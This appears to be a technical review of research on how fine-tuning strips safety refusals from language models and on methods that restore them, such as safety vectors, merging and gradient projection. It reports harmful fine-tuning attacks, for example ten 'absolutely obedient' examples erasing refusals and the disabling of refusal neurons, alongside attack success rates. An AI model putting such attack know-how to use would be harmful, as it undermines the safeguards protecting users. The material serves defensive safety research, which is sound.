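Models quickly recover their refusals. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to return the ASR to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. In *Safety at One Shot*, ten passes through a single refusal were enough to bring models back to about their original rates or below:

| Model | Original ASR | After SAMSum | After SAMSum and one refusal | After 100 harmful examples | After harmful examples and one refusal |
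|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

After the repair, Mistral and Qwen both ended slightly below their own original rates, even though the damage to each had been very different. This suggests the repair restored something specific to each model, since learning to refuse everything would have brought both rates close to zero. But the models may simply differ in how much they learn from one refusal.

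Fast relearning does not by itself prove that a model's refusals survived instruction tuning. A refusal is almost the same answer to every harmful request, so a model that already recognises harm may need only a few examples to learn it from scratch. Even a badly damaged model can learn it quickly. After training on 5,000 Alpaca examples, Llama's exam score was close to guessing, yet 50 refusals repaired its safety. Both studies checked for side effects with general benchmarks such as MMLU, which do not measure whether a model refuses harmless requests.

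Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They call forgetting "spurious" when a model keeps its knowledge but stops applying it to a task. They taught a small model facts about 100,000 fictional people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

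When Zheng and colleagues retrained the model on half of the old questions, its accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100%. The retraining data did not contain the answers to the other half, so the model must have retained them.

Zheng and colleagues also found that training on ten examples of an "absolutely obedient" assistant cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score from 100% to 0%, and that training on ten refusals restored it to about 99%. Easy recovery is weaker evidence here that the original refusals survived, because a model can give the same refusal to requests it has never seen. Their distinction between knowledge and the habit of applying it also allows for literal erasure. For safety, the surviving knowledge is the recognition of harm, and the lost habit is what safety training taught. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*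 (2025) explicitly connects this to shallow refusals, attributing both the loss and the easy recovery to changes in the first few tokens.

Huang and colleagues came closer to testing whether lost refusals are erased or only bypassed. They gave base models different amounts of safety training, then trained them on unsafe answers until their safety scores returned to the starting level. When they repeated the safety training, the models that had received more of it the first time relearned faster, although all the models began the repeat with almost the same score.

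A trace of the earlier safety training also remained in the models' probabilities. In one set of Gemma-2-2B runs, the average log-probability per token of the safe answers was −1.376 without earlier safety training and −1.041 after 1,024 steps of safety training and its reversal. The typical probability of a token thus rose from about 25% to 35%, even though the model was no safer than at the start.

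Huang and colleagues explain how a model can keep such a trace. Let S be the total probability of safe answers, and let π⁺ and π⁻ describe how probability is spread within the safe and unsafe answers. A small change in the model's output is then

ΔS(π⁺ − π⁻) + SΔπ⁺ + (1 − S)Δπ⁻.

Only the first term changes the safety score. Suppose a base model complies 70% of the time, refuses bluntly 15% of the time, and refuses politely 15% of the time. After safety training and its reversal, it might again comply 70% of the time but refuse politely 25% of the time and bluntly 5%. Its ASR would be unchanged, but it would have a head start in relearning polite refusals.

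This is the best evidence here that relearning draws on earlier safety training, but the trace that training left may be mostly stylistic. Both rounds of safety training used answers from the same source, and similar traces appeared when the researchers trained models to write positive or negative film reviews. They also used unsafe answers to reverse the safety training, so the experiment does not measure what remains after harmless fine-tuning.

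### Erosion after long training

Longer training might erase refusals that a short run only bypasses. Guo and colleagues used 10 repair examples after a short run and 50 after a longer one, which hints at this, but 10 might also have been enough after the longer run. In the experiment with fictional people, recoverable accuracy fell to 96% by the end of training on the new facts, so the model had actually lost a few of the old ones.

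Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, separate the two kinds of loss. They trained a small model on facts, such as home towns, about two groups of fictional people. Each group's answers came from a different half of a list. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from the second half. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly returned without retraining on that group, and then slowly declined.

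The researchers split the change in the model's answer scores for each old fact into the average change across old facts of the same type and a remainder specific to that fact. Subtracting the average change removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The collapse came from a shared shift towards the new answers, which hid the old facts, while the changes specific to each fact built up gradually and erased them.

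The shared shift does not always reverse by itself. Palit and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B on facts about real products, where a product's type hints at its manufacturer. The shift kept helping the model give the new answers, and recall of older facts never recovered on its own. Removing the strongest single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored recall of most of those older facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

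Harmless instruction data could cause a similar shift towards compliance, because nearly every answer starts by helping and nothing in the data trains the model to refuse again. The measurements by Cao and colleagues only partly fit this explanation. Harmful requests did move towards the harmless side just before the answer, but some moved much further than others, so part of the change is specific to particular requests. Changes of that kind caused the permanent loss in the experiments on facts. However, the fine-tuning runs on harmless data lasted only 200 steps, which is too short to show whether refusals erode in the same way.

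## Whether safety occupies its own part of the weights

If safety training changed only weights that ordinary tasks do not need, a developer could protect those weights during fine-tuning, or restore them afterwards, without hurting performance on the task. Several repair methods rely on a similar assumption. They treat safety as a direction in weight space and add that direction back to a fine-tuned model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

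### Task arithmetic

These methods build on *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before training, τ = θ_after − θ_before. A developer can apply it to any model with the same architecture:

θ_new = θ + λτ,

where λ sets the strength. Adding the vectors for several tasks gives one model that can do all of them, and subtracting a vector weakens the ability it came from. Neither operation needs further training.

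For example, suppose a network has two weights that start at (1, 1). Safety training moves them to (1, 3), so the safety vector is (0, 2). Training the starting network on mathematics instead moves them to (4, 1), so the task vector is (3, 0). Adding both vectors to the starting weights gives (4, 3), which keeps both changes because they affect different weights. Subtracting the safety vector from (4, 3) gives (4, 1), the same weights as training on mathematics alone.

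Real task vectors are rarely so separate. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that adding task vectors depends on their being roughly perpendicular, and that a large λ strengthens the new task's effect but can damage the model's general abilities.

### Adding a safety vector back

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, applied task arithmetic to lost refusals with a method called RESTA. They describe the change from fine-tuning as a useful shift minus some multiple of the safety vector:

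δ = δ_task − λδ_safe.

Adding γδ_safe to the fine-tuning change gives δ_task − (λ − γ)δ_safe, so the loss of safety disappears when γ equals λ. Suppose fine-tuning on mathematics moves the example's safe network from (1, 3) to (4, 2). The change is (3, −1), or (3, 0) − 0.5 × (0, 2). Adding half the safety vector gives (4, 3), which has both abilities.

The equation alone is not evidence, because it holds for any change and any λ if δ_task is set to whatever remains. It can be tested if δ_task is perpendicular to δ_safe, because λ must then equal −(δ · δ_safe) / |δ_safe|².

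The difference between a chat model and its base model would be an obvious safety vector, but it also contains what the model learned about being helpful. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with unsafe answers and subtracted the result from the original model. They added half of this vector (γ = 0.5) to models fine-tuned on general instructions in English, Chinese or Hindi, on code, or on mathematics. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged over the five kinds of data:

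| Test | Original | LoRA | LoRA, then RESTA | Full fine-tuning | Full, then RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATQA | 2.2 | 33.6 | 13.2 | 22.2 | 4.7 |
| HarmfulQA | 1.5 | 18.2 | 5.9 | 10.6 | 1.5 |
| AdversarialQA | 1.5 | 29.7 | 10.3 | 12.0 | 2.6 |
| DangerousQA | 1.5 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 0.7 |

The 100 harmful questions came from CATQA, so the other three tests are better evidence that the vector works on new requests. The vector also roughly halved unsafe answers to a Vietnamese version of CATQA. It did little harm to task performance. Accuracy on mathematics stayed at 26.4% with LoRA, and the score on code fell from 15.9% to 14.6%.

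RESTA may not work for the reason its equation suggests. *AsFT* found that harmful fine-tuning is nearly perpendicular to the difference between Llama-2's chat and base models, with an average cosine of 0.0006. If that difference were the safety vector, λ would be almost zero and there would be almost nothing to restore. RESTA instead gets its vector by reversing harmful fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues saw with Dolly that harmless fine-tuning can move a model along such harmful directions and hardly at all along a safety direction. Adding RESTA's vector may therefore undo a general shift towards compliance or a new answering style, without restoring anything that safety training put in.

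### Damage to the task

In later experiments, RESTA reduced accuracy on the fine-tuned task much more. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, applied RESTA to a fully fine-tuned model with 1.1 billion parameters. Fine-tuning had raised the model's accuracy on school mathematics from 1.3% to 15.1%, and RESTA cut it to 2.9%. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to sort questions from Yahoo Answers by topic. RESTA lowered its accuracy from 63% to 25%, and the model still refused only 33% of the harmful requests in AdvBench.

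This difference may be partly because Zhou and colleagues added the whole safety vector, whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues added half. In the two-weight example, suppose the network refuses when its second weight, w₂, is above 2.5, and its loss on mathematics rises by (w₂ − 2)². Fine-tuning left w₂ at 2. Adding half the safety vector moves w₂ to 3, which restores refusals and raises the loss by 1. Adding all of it moves w₂ to 4, which raises the loss by 4 with no further gain in refusals. Here the same weight affects both refusals and mathematics, so a safety vector can restore refusals even when safety has no weights of its own.

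LSSF tries to keep only the part of the vector that matters for safety. Zhou and colleagues build it in three steps:

1. Fine-tune the safe model on 500 harmful questions and answers, and reverse the change to get a safety vector.
2. Run 128 harmful requests with refusals through the safe model, record the outputs of each linear layer, and use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which those outputs vary most.
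3. Project the safety vector onto these directions and add the result to the fine-tuned model. The number of directions differs from layer to layer.

On Yahoo Answers, the repaired Llama model refused at least 99% of harmful requests on three tests and kept an accuracy of 64%. The ordinary fine-tuned model had refused only 4% of the requests in AdvBench, but its training data included 500 harmful examples, so this is not a test of harmless fine-tuning.

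Another experiment gives better evidence that safety can be separated from other abilities. Zhou and colleagues trained the original Llama model on a data set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The trained model refused 98% of AdvBench requests, up from 87%, but its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 68.3 to 20.0. They then added to the original model only the part of the weight change that lay in the directions LSSF kept. This model also refused 98% of the requests, and it scored 68.5 on the reasoning tasks, so most of the damage to reasoning came from changes outside those directions.

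That result does not show that those directions are exclusive to safety. A layer's outputs may vary in much the same directions for any text, and Zhou and colleagues did not compare the safety directions with directions from harmless prompts. Projection also shortens the vector, so scaling down the full vector might have avoided some of the damage. Their mathematical argument assumes that whatever harms general abilities lies outside the leading directions, which is the point in question.

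Yi, Zheng and colleagues developed SOMF to locate safety in individual weights. It learns a mask over the task vector from fine-tuning, which sets whether each weight keeps its fine-tuned value (1) or returns to its value in the safe model (0). They train the mask by DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. To score a model, they had GPT-3.5 compare the safety of its answers with that of answers from a model without safety training. On CATQA, the average score was 76 before fine-tuning with LoRA, 37 after it, 52 with RESTA and 77 with the better SOMF mask. Mathematics accuracy after full fine-tuning stayed at about 15% with SOMF.

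SOMF's success is weaker evidence for a separate safety region than it appears, because learning the mask is a new round of safety training. A network with billions of adjustable mask values could learn to refuse again even if every weight served both safety and other tasks. Training the weights directly on the same pairs would be a useful comparison.

### Returning towards the original model

A simpler repair uses neither a safety vector nor safety data. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, average the original and fine-tuned weights:

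θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_original + λθ_fine-tuned.

This is the original model plus λ times the task vector, so merging only makes the fine-tuning change smaller. They fine-tuned three models on harmless data for four tasks, with three random seeds each, and chose λ by performance on the task. These are attack success rates (ASRs) on HEx-PHI for two of the models:

| Task | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | Llama-3-8B, merged | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5-7B, merged |
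|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 12.4% | 6.4% | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 4.1% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Code | 11.7% | 4.3% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Using tools | 3.5% | 2.4% | 8.1% | 9.4% |

The original rates were 1.2% for Llama and 9.1% for Qwen. In seven of these eight cases, the merged model also did better on the task than the fine-tuned model.

The curvature of the losses can explain why merging helps, even if safety has no separate weights. Suppose that the safety loss is lowest at the original weights, the task loss is lowest at the fine-tuned weights, and each rises with the square of the distance from its minimum. Averaging the two sets of weights then leaves a quarter of the safety damage and keeps three quarters of the task improvement. Merging also restored Llama's ability to follow precise formatting instructions, which fine-tuning had weakened, so its benefit is not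 specific to safety.

AsFT limits the change during training. It takes the difference d between the chat and base models as the direction of safety and splits the fine-tuning change ΔW into a part along d and a perpendicular part. It then adds a penalty to the task loss:

L = L_task + λ|ΔW_perpendicular|.

In three models, the AsFT researchers found that the weights could move 13 to 67 times as far along d as along a harmful direction before the model became unsafe. The penalty is meant to keep training inside the narrow region where the model stays safe. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on four tasks, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. AsFT lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 35.5% to 6.9% and raised average task performance from 63.1% to 65.6%. With no harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning on news classification left the rate of harmful answers at 2.4%, so AsFT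 had little damage to prevent there.

If d is a single direction, the penalty applies to almost any movement. A cosine of 0.0006 means more than 99.999% of the squared length of a harmful update is perpendicular to d. AsFT may therefore work mainly by keeping the model close to its original weights. The researchers also tested a penalty on movement along d, which did not reduce harmful answers, but so little of the movement was along d that this penalty could hardly have had an effect. A plain penalty on the total distance from the original weights would be a better comparison.

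A variant of AsFT gives clearer evidence that the direction of weight changes matters. It penalises only changes along directions learned from harmful data. This lowered harmful answers from 14.8% to 9.0% on average, with no loss of accuracy. However, the user's data again included harmful examples, so the penalty targeted the change those examples would cause.

### A search for a safety subspace

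In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested whether safety has a linear subspace of its own, meaning a set of directions that a developer could keep or remove without affecting other abilities. They used five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took candidate subspaces from the full difference in weights between a chat model and its base, and from the change in weights after training a base model only on safe answers.

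For each weight matrix, they used singular value decomposition to rank the update's directions by their share of the change. If the columns of U are the top k directions, the matrix P = UUᵀ projects any other update onto them. They fine-tuned the safe models on mathematics or on harmful answers, then kept only the part PΔ of each new update Δ. As controls, they chose k of the ranked directions at random, or took directions from a random matrix.

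Keeping a given number of directions preserved about the same share of an update's squared length, whether the update was useful or harmful and whether the directions were leading or random. The effects on behaviour differed. The table below shows results for the chat models with a quarter of the directions kept. Each figure is the rise in harmfulness, or in mathematics accuracy, as a percentage of the rise from the complete update. The random directions come from the same decomposition as the leading ones.

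| Model | Harm, leading | Harm, random | Mathematics, leading | Mathematics, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 20% | 43% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35% | 12% | 27% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 17% | 0% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39% | 24% | 35% | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B | 36% | 10% | 40% | 30% |
| Average | 37% | 17% | 29% | 19% |

The leading directions made both kinds of update more effective, so Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is generally sensitive to them. The results broadly support this, but the advantage over random directions was larger for harm (20 percentage points) than for mathematics (10). This difference could be noise, since accuracy is rounded to whole points and rose by only 7 to 23 points in total. It could also mean that these directions matter somewhat more for safety.

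The researchers then tested whether they could remove harm selectively. They trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers and deleted the leading directions from the update, keeping (I − P)Δ. Harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together. Deleting the leading directions reduced mathematics accuracy more than deleting random ones did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate. This is a serious problem for defences that project a finished update away from such directions.

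### What subspace overlap measures

The leading directions of safety training might simply be the wrong ones, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates with each other. For each update they kept the fewest directions that held a chosen share of its squared length. If Q₁ and Q₂ contain the directions from two updates, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions, their overlap is

|Q₁ᵀQ₂|² / min(k₁, k₂).

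The overlap is 0 when the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other. For random subspaces of a D-dimensional space, its expected value is max(k₁, k₂)/D. For example, in three dimensions, the plane of the first two axes and the plane of the last two share one axis. Their overlap is 0.5, which is less than the two thirds expected by chance.

All the pairs of updates overlapped more than chance would predict. If safety had its own subspace, the updates that create and remove it should overlap most. But in the chat models, the harmful update overlapped most with the useful one, as did the safety update in the models trained only on safe answers. The results held in each layer and in a Llama model whose safety training used DPO.

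The overlap measure compares only the directions in which an update changes a matrix's output, so it misses differences in which inputs the update responds to. An update of the form uvᵀ adds u to the output when the input resembles v. Two updates uv₁ᵀ and uv₂ᵀ therefore have an overlap of 1 even if v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular, although the updates are then perpendicular as sets of weights and respond to different inputs. Safety and mathematics updates could similarly share output directions while responding to different requests.

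A similar caution applies to the models' activations. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and mathematical prompts activated overlapping subspaces, and that two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with mathematical prompts. Yet the simple probes in Cao and colleagues' experiments reliably separated harmful from harmless requests. A probe needs only one direction along which the requests differ, and that direction can lie inside a large subspace that both kinds of request use.

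### Reconciling the results

Ponkshe and colleagues accept that some directions can strongly control refusals in a given model, but they reject the claim that those directions are exclusive to safety and stay the same when the model changes. Restoring refusals requires only that such directions exist in the given model. A vector can push refusals back above their threshold while changing other abilities too little to matter. RESTA did this at half strength but failed to do so in later tests.

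The location of effective repairs also varies by model. *Panacea* (2025) adds an optimised change to the weights after fine-tuning. This lowered harmful scores by 4 to 24 percentage points, depending on the task, with little effect on performance. The largest changes were in the early layers of Llama-2-7B but in the middle and later layers of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B.

The negative result from Ponkshe and colleagues does not directly cover LSSF, because they chose directions from the weight updates, while LSSF chooses them from a model's activations on harmful requests. Their useful task was also mathematics, and training on mathematics often leaves refusals intact. Repeating the projections on updates from Alpaca or Dolly would show whether the damage to safety from harmless instructions is any easier to separate.

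### Over-refusal and random controls

The main evaluations of RESTA, LSSF, SOMF, merging and AsFT did not test whether the repaired models refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. SOMF's test of helpfulness used only harmful instructions, and scores on classification or mathematics do not measure over-refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues tested two Qwen models on XSTest and found that, after their projections, the models refused about 3 to 6% of safe prompts.

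Over-refusal is a particular concern when a repair makes a model refuse more than it originally did. After full fine-tuning and RESTA, Llama-2 gave fewer unsafe answers on DangerousQA than the original model. LSSF brought Llama-3.1's refusal rate on AdvBench to 100%, compared with 87% for the released model. Merging is less likely to cause over-refusal because it only moves the weights back towards the original.

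None of the studies of methods for restoring safety compared the repair with a random vector of equal length. The closest comparison was with DARE, which sets random entries of the task vector to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. Bhardwaj and colleagues dropped 30% of the entries, which is equivalent to adding a random vector about 65% as long as the task vector. With LoRA, DARE lowered unsafe answers on CATQA only from 33.6% to 31.5%, while RESTA lowered them to 13.2%. A random change of that size therefore did not restore refusals, although its length may not match that of RESTA's vector.

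A repair that works better than adding a random vector may still not be specific to safety, because a random vector has little effect on a model's behavior. A harder test would be to fine-tune the original model on unrelated harmless data, reverse the resulting weight change, scale it to the length of the safety vector, and add it in place of that vector. Merging is close to this test because it subtracts part of the model's own task vector. It cut the ASR of the Llama model trained on medical advice from 38.9% to 4.1% without any safety data.

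## Remedies that remove gradient conflict

If gradient conflict causes the loss of refusals, deleting the conflicting part of each update during fine-tuning should prevent that loss. Yi and colleagues designed SafeGrad to do this for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data and hold a small set of trusted safety examples. At each training step it works as follows:

1. Compute the user gradient g_u on a batch of the customer's data and the safety gradient g_s on a batch of safety examples.
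2. If their dot product is negative, project g_u as PCGrad does, so that it becomes perpendicular to g_s. Otherwise leave it alone.
3. Add ρg_s, where ρ is normally 1, and hand the sum to the optimiser.

PCGrad alters both gradients, but SafeGrad never alters the safety gradient. A small enough plain gradient step therefore always lowers the safety loss on the current batch, though it can raise the loss on the user's task. (The guarantee does not strictly hold with AdamW, which Yi and colleagues used.)

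SafeGrad also changes the safety loss to penalise KL divergence from the original model on safety prompts. Ordinary training on refusals raises the probability of the exact tokens in the example answers, while the KL penalty preserves the probabilities of all the other tokens too.

In the main experiment, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples. Between 5% and 25% of these were harmful, and the rest came from SST2, a task of labelling film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the harmful score, which is the percentage of 1,000 harmful requests that the model answered unsafely:

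| Method | 5% harmful | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | Mean | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 49.4 | 94.3 |
| Mixing in 100 safety examples | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 | 22.8 | 94.2 |
| SafeGrad, same 100 examples | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 93.7 |

With SafeGrad, the harmful score hardly rose as the share of harmful data increased, averaging 2.9% for Llama-3-8B and 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. SafeGrad lowered accuracy by about half a point, but when the harmless part of the data was school mathematics, Gemma's accuracy was higher with SafeGrad (66.2%) than with plain fine-tuning (60.0%). SafeGrad uses almost four times as much GPU memory and time as plain fine-tuning, partly because the original model has to run alongside the new one.

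### How much comes from the projection

One ablation separates the effect of the projection from that of the KL loss. With 20% harmful data, mixing in safety examples gave a harmful score of 32.7%. Projection with an ordinary refusal loss gave 11.7%, and projection with the KL loss gave 4.4%. The projection appears to have lowered the score by 21 points and the KL loss by another 7.

The KL loss may account for more of the improvement, but Yi and colleagues did not test it without the projection. When they cut the safety set to ten examples, with 10% harmful data, projection with the refusal loss left a harmful score of 31.5%, nearly twice the score from mixing in 100 examples. Projection with the KL loss lowered the score to 4.6% using ten examples.

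In the comparison with mixing, SafeGrad also gives safety more weight. Adding 100 safety examples to 1,000 user examples gives safety about a tenth of the weight of the user's task, counting by examples. SafeGrad draws a safety batch at every step and weights the two losses equally, so safety counts for about ten times as much even before any projection.

The projection itself only raises that weight further. When the gradients conflict, SafeGrad's update equals

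g_u + (ρ + |cos φ| · |g_u| / |g_s|) g_s.

In the earlier example, where the user gradient is (3, −1) and the safety gradient is (0, 2), the projection raises the coefficient on safety from 1 to 1.5. Yi and colleagues measured an average cosine of −0.05 with 25% harmful data. At that cosine, the coefficient rises to only 1.05 if the gradients are equally long, but to 1.5 if the user gradient is ten times as long. The projection may matter more with the KL loss, because its gradient is very short while the model stays close to the original.

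Comparing SafeGrad with a plain weighted sum that uses the same safety batches and a tuned ρ would show how much the projection adds. Yi and colleagues varied ρ from 0.5 to 100, but only with the projection, and the harmful score stayed between 3.4% and 4.4%. They also compared SafeGrad with PTST, which omits the safety system prompt during fine-tuning and restores it when people use the model. PTST computes no safety gradient, yet its mean harmful score was 11.7%, about half that of mixing in safety examples.

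### Conflict on harmless data

Yi and colleagues do not report harmful scores for data with no harmful examples. With a refusal loss, the projection should do little on such data, because the average cosine is slightly positive and most of the conflicts it detects would be noise between batches. The closest case they tested is 5% harmful data, where mixing in safety examples worked as well as SafeGrad. The KL loss could still help on harmless data by keeping the model close to the original, whether or not the two tasks conflict.

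*NeuronGuard* reports frequent conflict on harmless SST2 data, but its safety loss is much more demanding. The method aims to protect models against jailbreaks and attackers who disable the neurons most responsible for refusals. Every 200 steps, it fits a linear classifier at each layer to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It then zeroes the 5% of neurons with the largest classifier weights and trains the model to refuse without them. Learning to refuse without those neurons can compete with learning SST2 even if training on SST2 doesn't affect the model's existing refusals.

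When the gradients conflict, *NeuronGuard* picks one of the two at random, projects it and leaves the other unchanged, so neither objective has a lasting advantage. The researchers compared this with two alternatives on Llama-3.1-8B, averaging over ten random seeds:

| Projection | SST2 accuracy | ASR, neurons disabled | ASR, five jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 80% | 10–15% |
| Both gradients | 66% | 22% | 6–17% |
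| One at random | 92% | 4% | 0–1% |

SST2 has two labels, so the model trained without projection did little better than guessing. The direction of the updates cannot easily explain why random projection reached 92%, although that result looks like strong evidence for projection. In the two-weight example, random projection produces either (3, 2) or (3.6, 0.8). Their average, (3.3, 1.4), is exactly halfway between the plain sum (3, 1) and the two-sided projection (3.6, 1.8), and the same holds for any pair of conflicting gradients. Random projection should therefore get results somewhere near those of the other two methods, but 92% is far above both.

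The researchers project only one gradient because, they say, projecting both would shrink the update. In the example, however, projecting both gives the longest update. The plain sum did worse on both the task and safety, which suggests that training went wrong rather than that one objective improved at the other's expense. Kurin and colleagues traced similar gaps to poorly tuned baselines. In this study, the researchers varied the weight on safety only when using projection, so a lower weight might have improved the plain sum's results.

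### Conflict-averse preference training

Helpfulness and harmlessness labels often disagree about the same pair of answers, so joint preference training gives these methods more conflict to work on. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, adapt an optimiser called conflict-averse gradient descent to DPO. The developer chooses a weight w_i for each objective, and the weighted gradient is g₀ = Σ w_i g_i. The method, RACO, looks within a distance c|g₀| of g₀ for the update that most improves whichever objective would improve least. This leads to

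G = g₀ + c|g₀| · (Σ p_i g_i) / |Σ p_i g_i|,

where the optimiser chooses the coefficients p_i at each step. In large models the correction tended to favour the objective that the developer cared about less. RACO therefore clips each p_i so that it cannot exceed w_i. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the coefficients are 0.3 and 0.7, clipping changes the coefficients to 0.3 and 0.2. The second objective's share of the correction falls from 70% to 40%.

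The researchers prove that, with small enough steps, RACO can converge only to points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. Ordinary training on the weighted loss can stop at the same points. Any advantage of RACO must come from reaching one of them faster, from reaching a better one, or from where the model is when training ends.

RACO's main baseline is DPO on the plain weighted sum. The researchers ran both methods at the same five weights, which is a fairer test than a comparison with one fixed mixture. One task was to write summaries that were both good and short. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was the longer one. No update can improve both objectives on such a pair, so any joint gain has to come from the other 40%. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, both methods taught Llama-3.1-8B to prefer better summaries, but only RACO also strengthened its preference for shorter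 ones.

The results on safety are less consistent. The researchers trained instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B on safety comparisons, and RACO generally achieved better trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness, as scored by reward models. They also had GPT-5.1 judge the answers, giving priority to harmlessness. When helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, RACO beat each of the two baselines in more than half of the comparisons for all four models. At lower weights, some win rates fell below half, to as low as 43%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, where chance alone typically moves a win rate by five or six points.

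Unless the optimiser rescales its gradients, some of RACO's benefit could also come from larger update steps, which have nothing to do with conflict. The correction can make the update up to 1 + c times as long, and the researchers tuned c for each model, choosing values from 0.4 to 0.8.

### Correcting length instead of direction

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds on multiple-gradient descent, which uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients as its update. For the gradients (3, −1) and (0, 2), this is one third of the first plus two thirds of the second, or (1, 1). Its dot product with each gradient is 2, so a small step lowers both losses by the same amount. Equal decreases are wasteful when one objective is nearly optimized and the other is far from it. The paper's method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length, or by its length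 squared, before finding the average, so that objectives with longer gradients improve faster.

With two objectives, once two different gradients are each divided by their length, their shortest weighted average always gives each a weight of one half, whatever the angle between them. This version of GAPO therefore doesn't need to calculate the weights, and simply adds the two rescaled gradients whether or not they conflict. It deals with unequal lengths, which Yu and colleagues listed as a separate condition from conflict in their tragic triad.

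The researchers trained Mistral-7B with reinforcement learning on rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, using gradients from only the last layer to save memory. On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, multiple-gradient descent scored 7.3 for helpfulness and 5.9 for harmlessness. Dividing by length raised these scores to 7.5 and 7.9. The scores came from the same reward models that guided the training, but GPT-4o also rated this version well on both.

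A variant called P-GAPO lets the developer weight the rescaled gradients. It gave better results than training on a weighted sum of the rewards when the weight on helpfulness was 0.4 or 0.6, and slightly worse results at 0.2 or 0.8. Because P-GAPO also uses a weighted sum of gradients, with coefficients that depend on the gradients' lengths, its gains are evidence for better weighting rather than for removing conflict.

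### The safety tax

Safety training can also overwrite a model's other abilities when it comes last, an effect known as the alignment tax or safety tax. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in s1.1-32B, a reasoning model made by training a Qwen model on worked solutions. They fine-tuned all its weights on 1,000 safety examples for five passes. One data set, DirectRefusal, pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal. The other, a sample of SafeChain, contains long reasoning.

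| Model | Mean accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen model before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when reasoning and safety are trained one after the other. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes inevitability in its definition of the tax. But *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as whatever drop in reasoning performance follows safety training, which may be zero.

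The data support the cautious definition better. DirectRefusal teaches the model to think briefly as well as to refuse, and the model's accuracy fell below that of the Qwen model before reasoning training, so much of the loss may come from imitating short reasoning. SafeChain also shows that a model can lose accuracy without becoming safer. Training LIMO-32B, another reasoning model, on SafeChain lowered its accuracy on a test of graduate-level science from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its harmful score rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. A DeepSeek model trained on SafeChain lost only one point on the same test, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, but the trained model's harmful score was still 42.1%.

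If the form of the data causes much of the safety tax, better data should reduce it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts to do this, including one that filters safety reasoning written by an existing reasoning model. Another method freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning.

### Projecting the safety gradient

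Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, apply projection to the safety tax. They take 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones, and use batches of each to compute two reference gradients. Their method, OGPSA, removes from the safety gradient everything that lies in the plane of these two:

g̃_s = g_s − U(Uᵀg_s),

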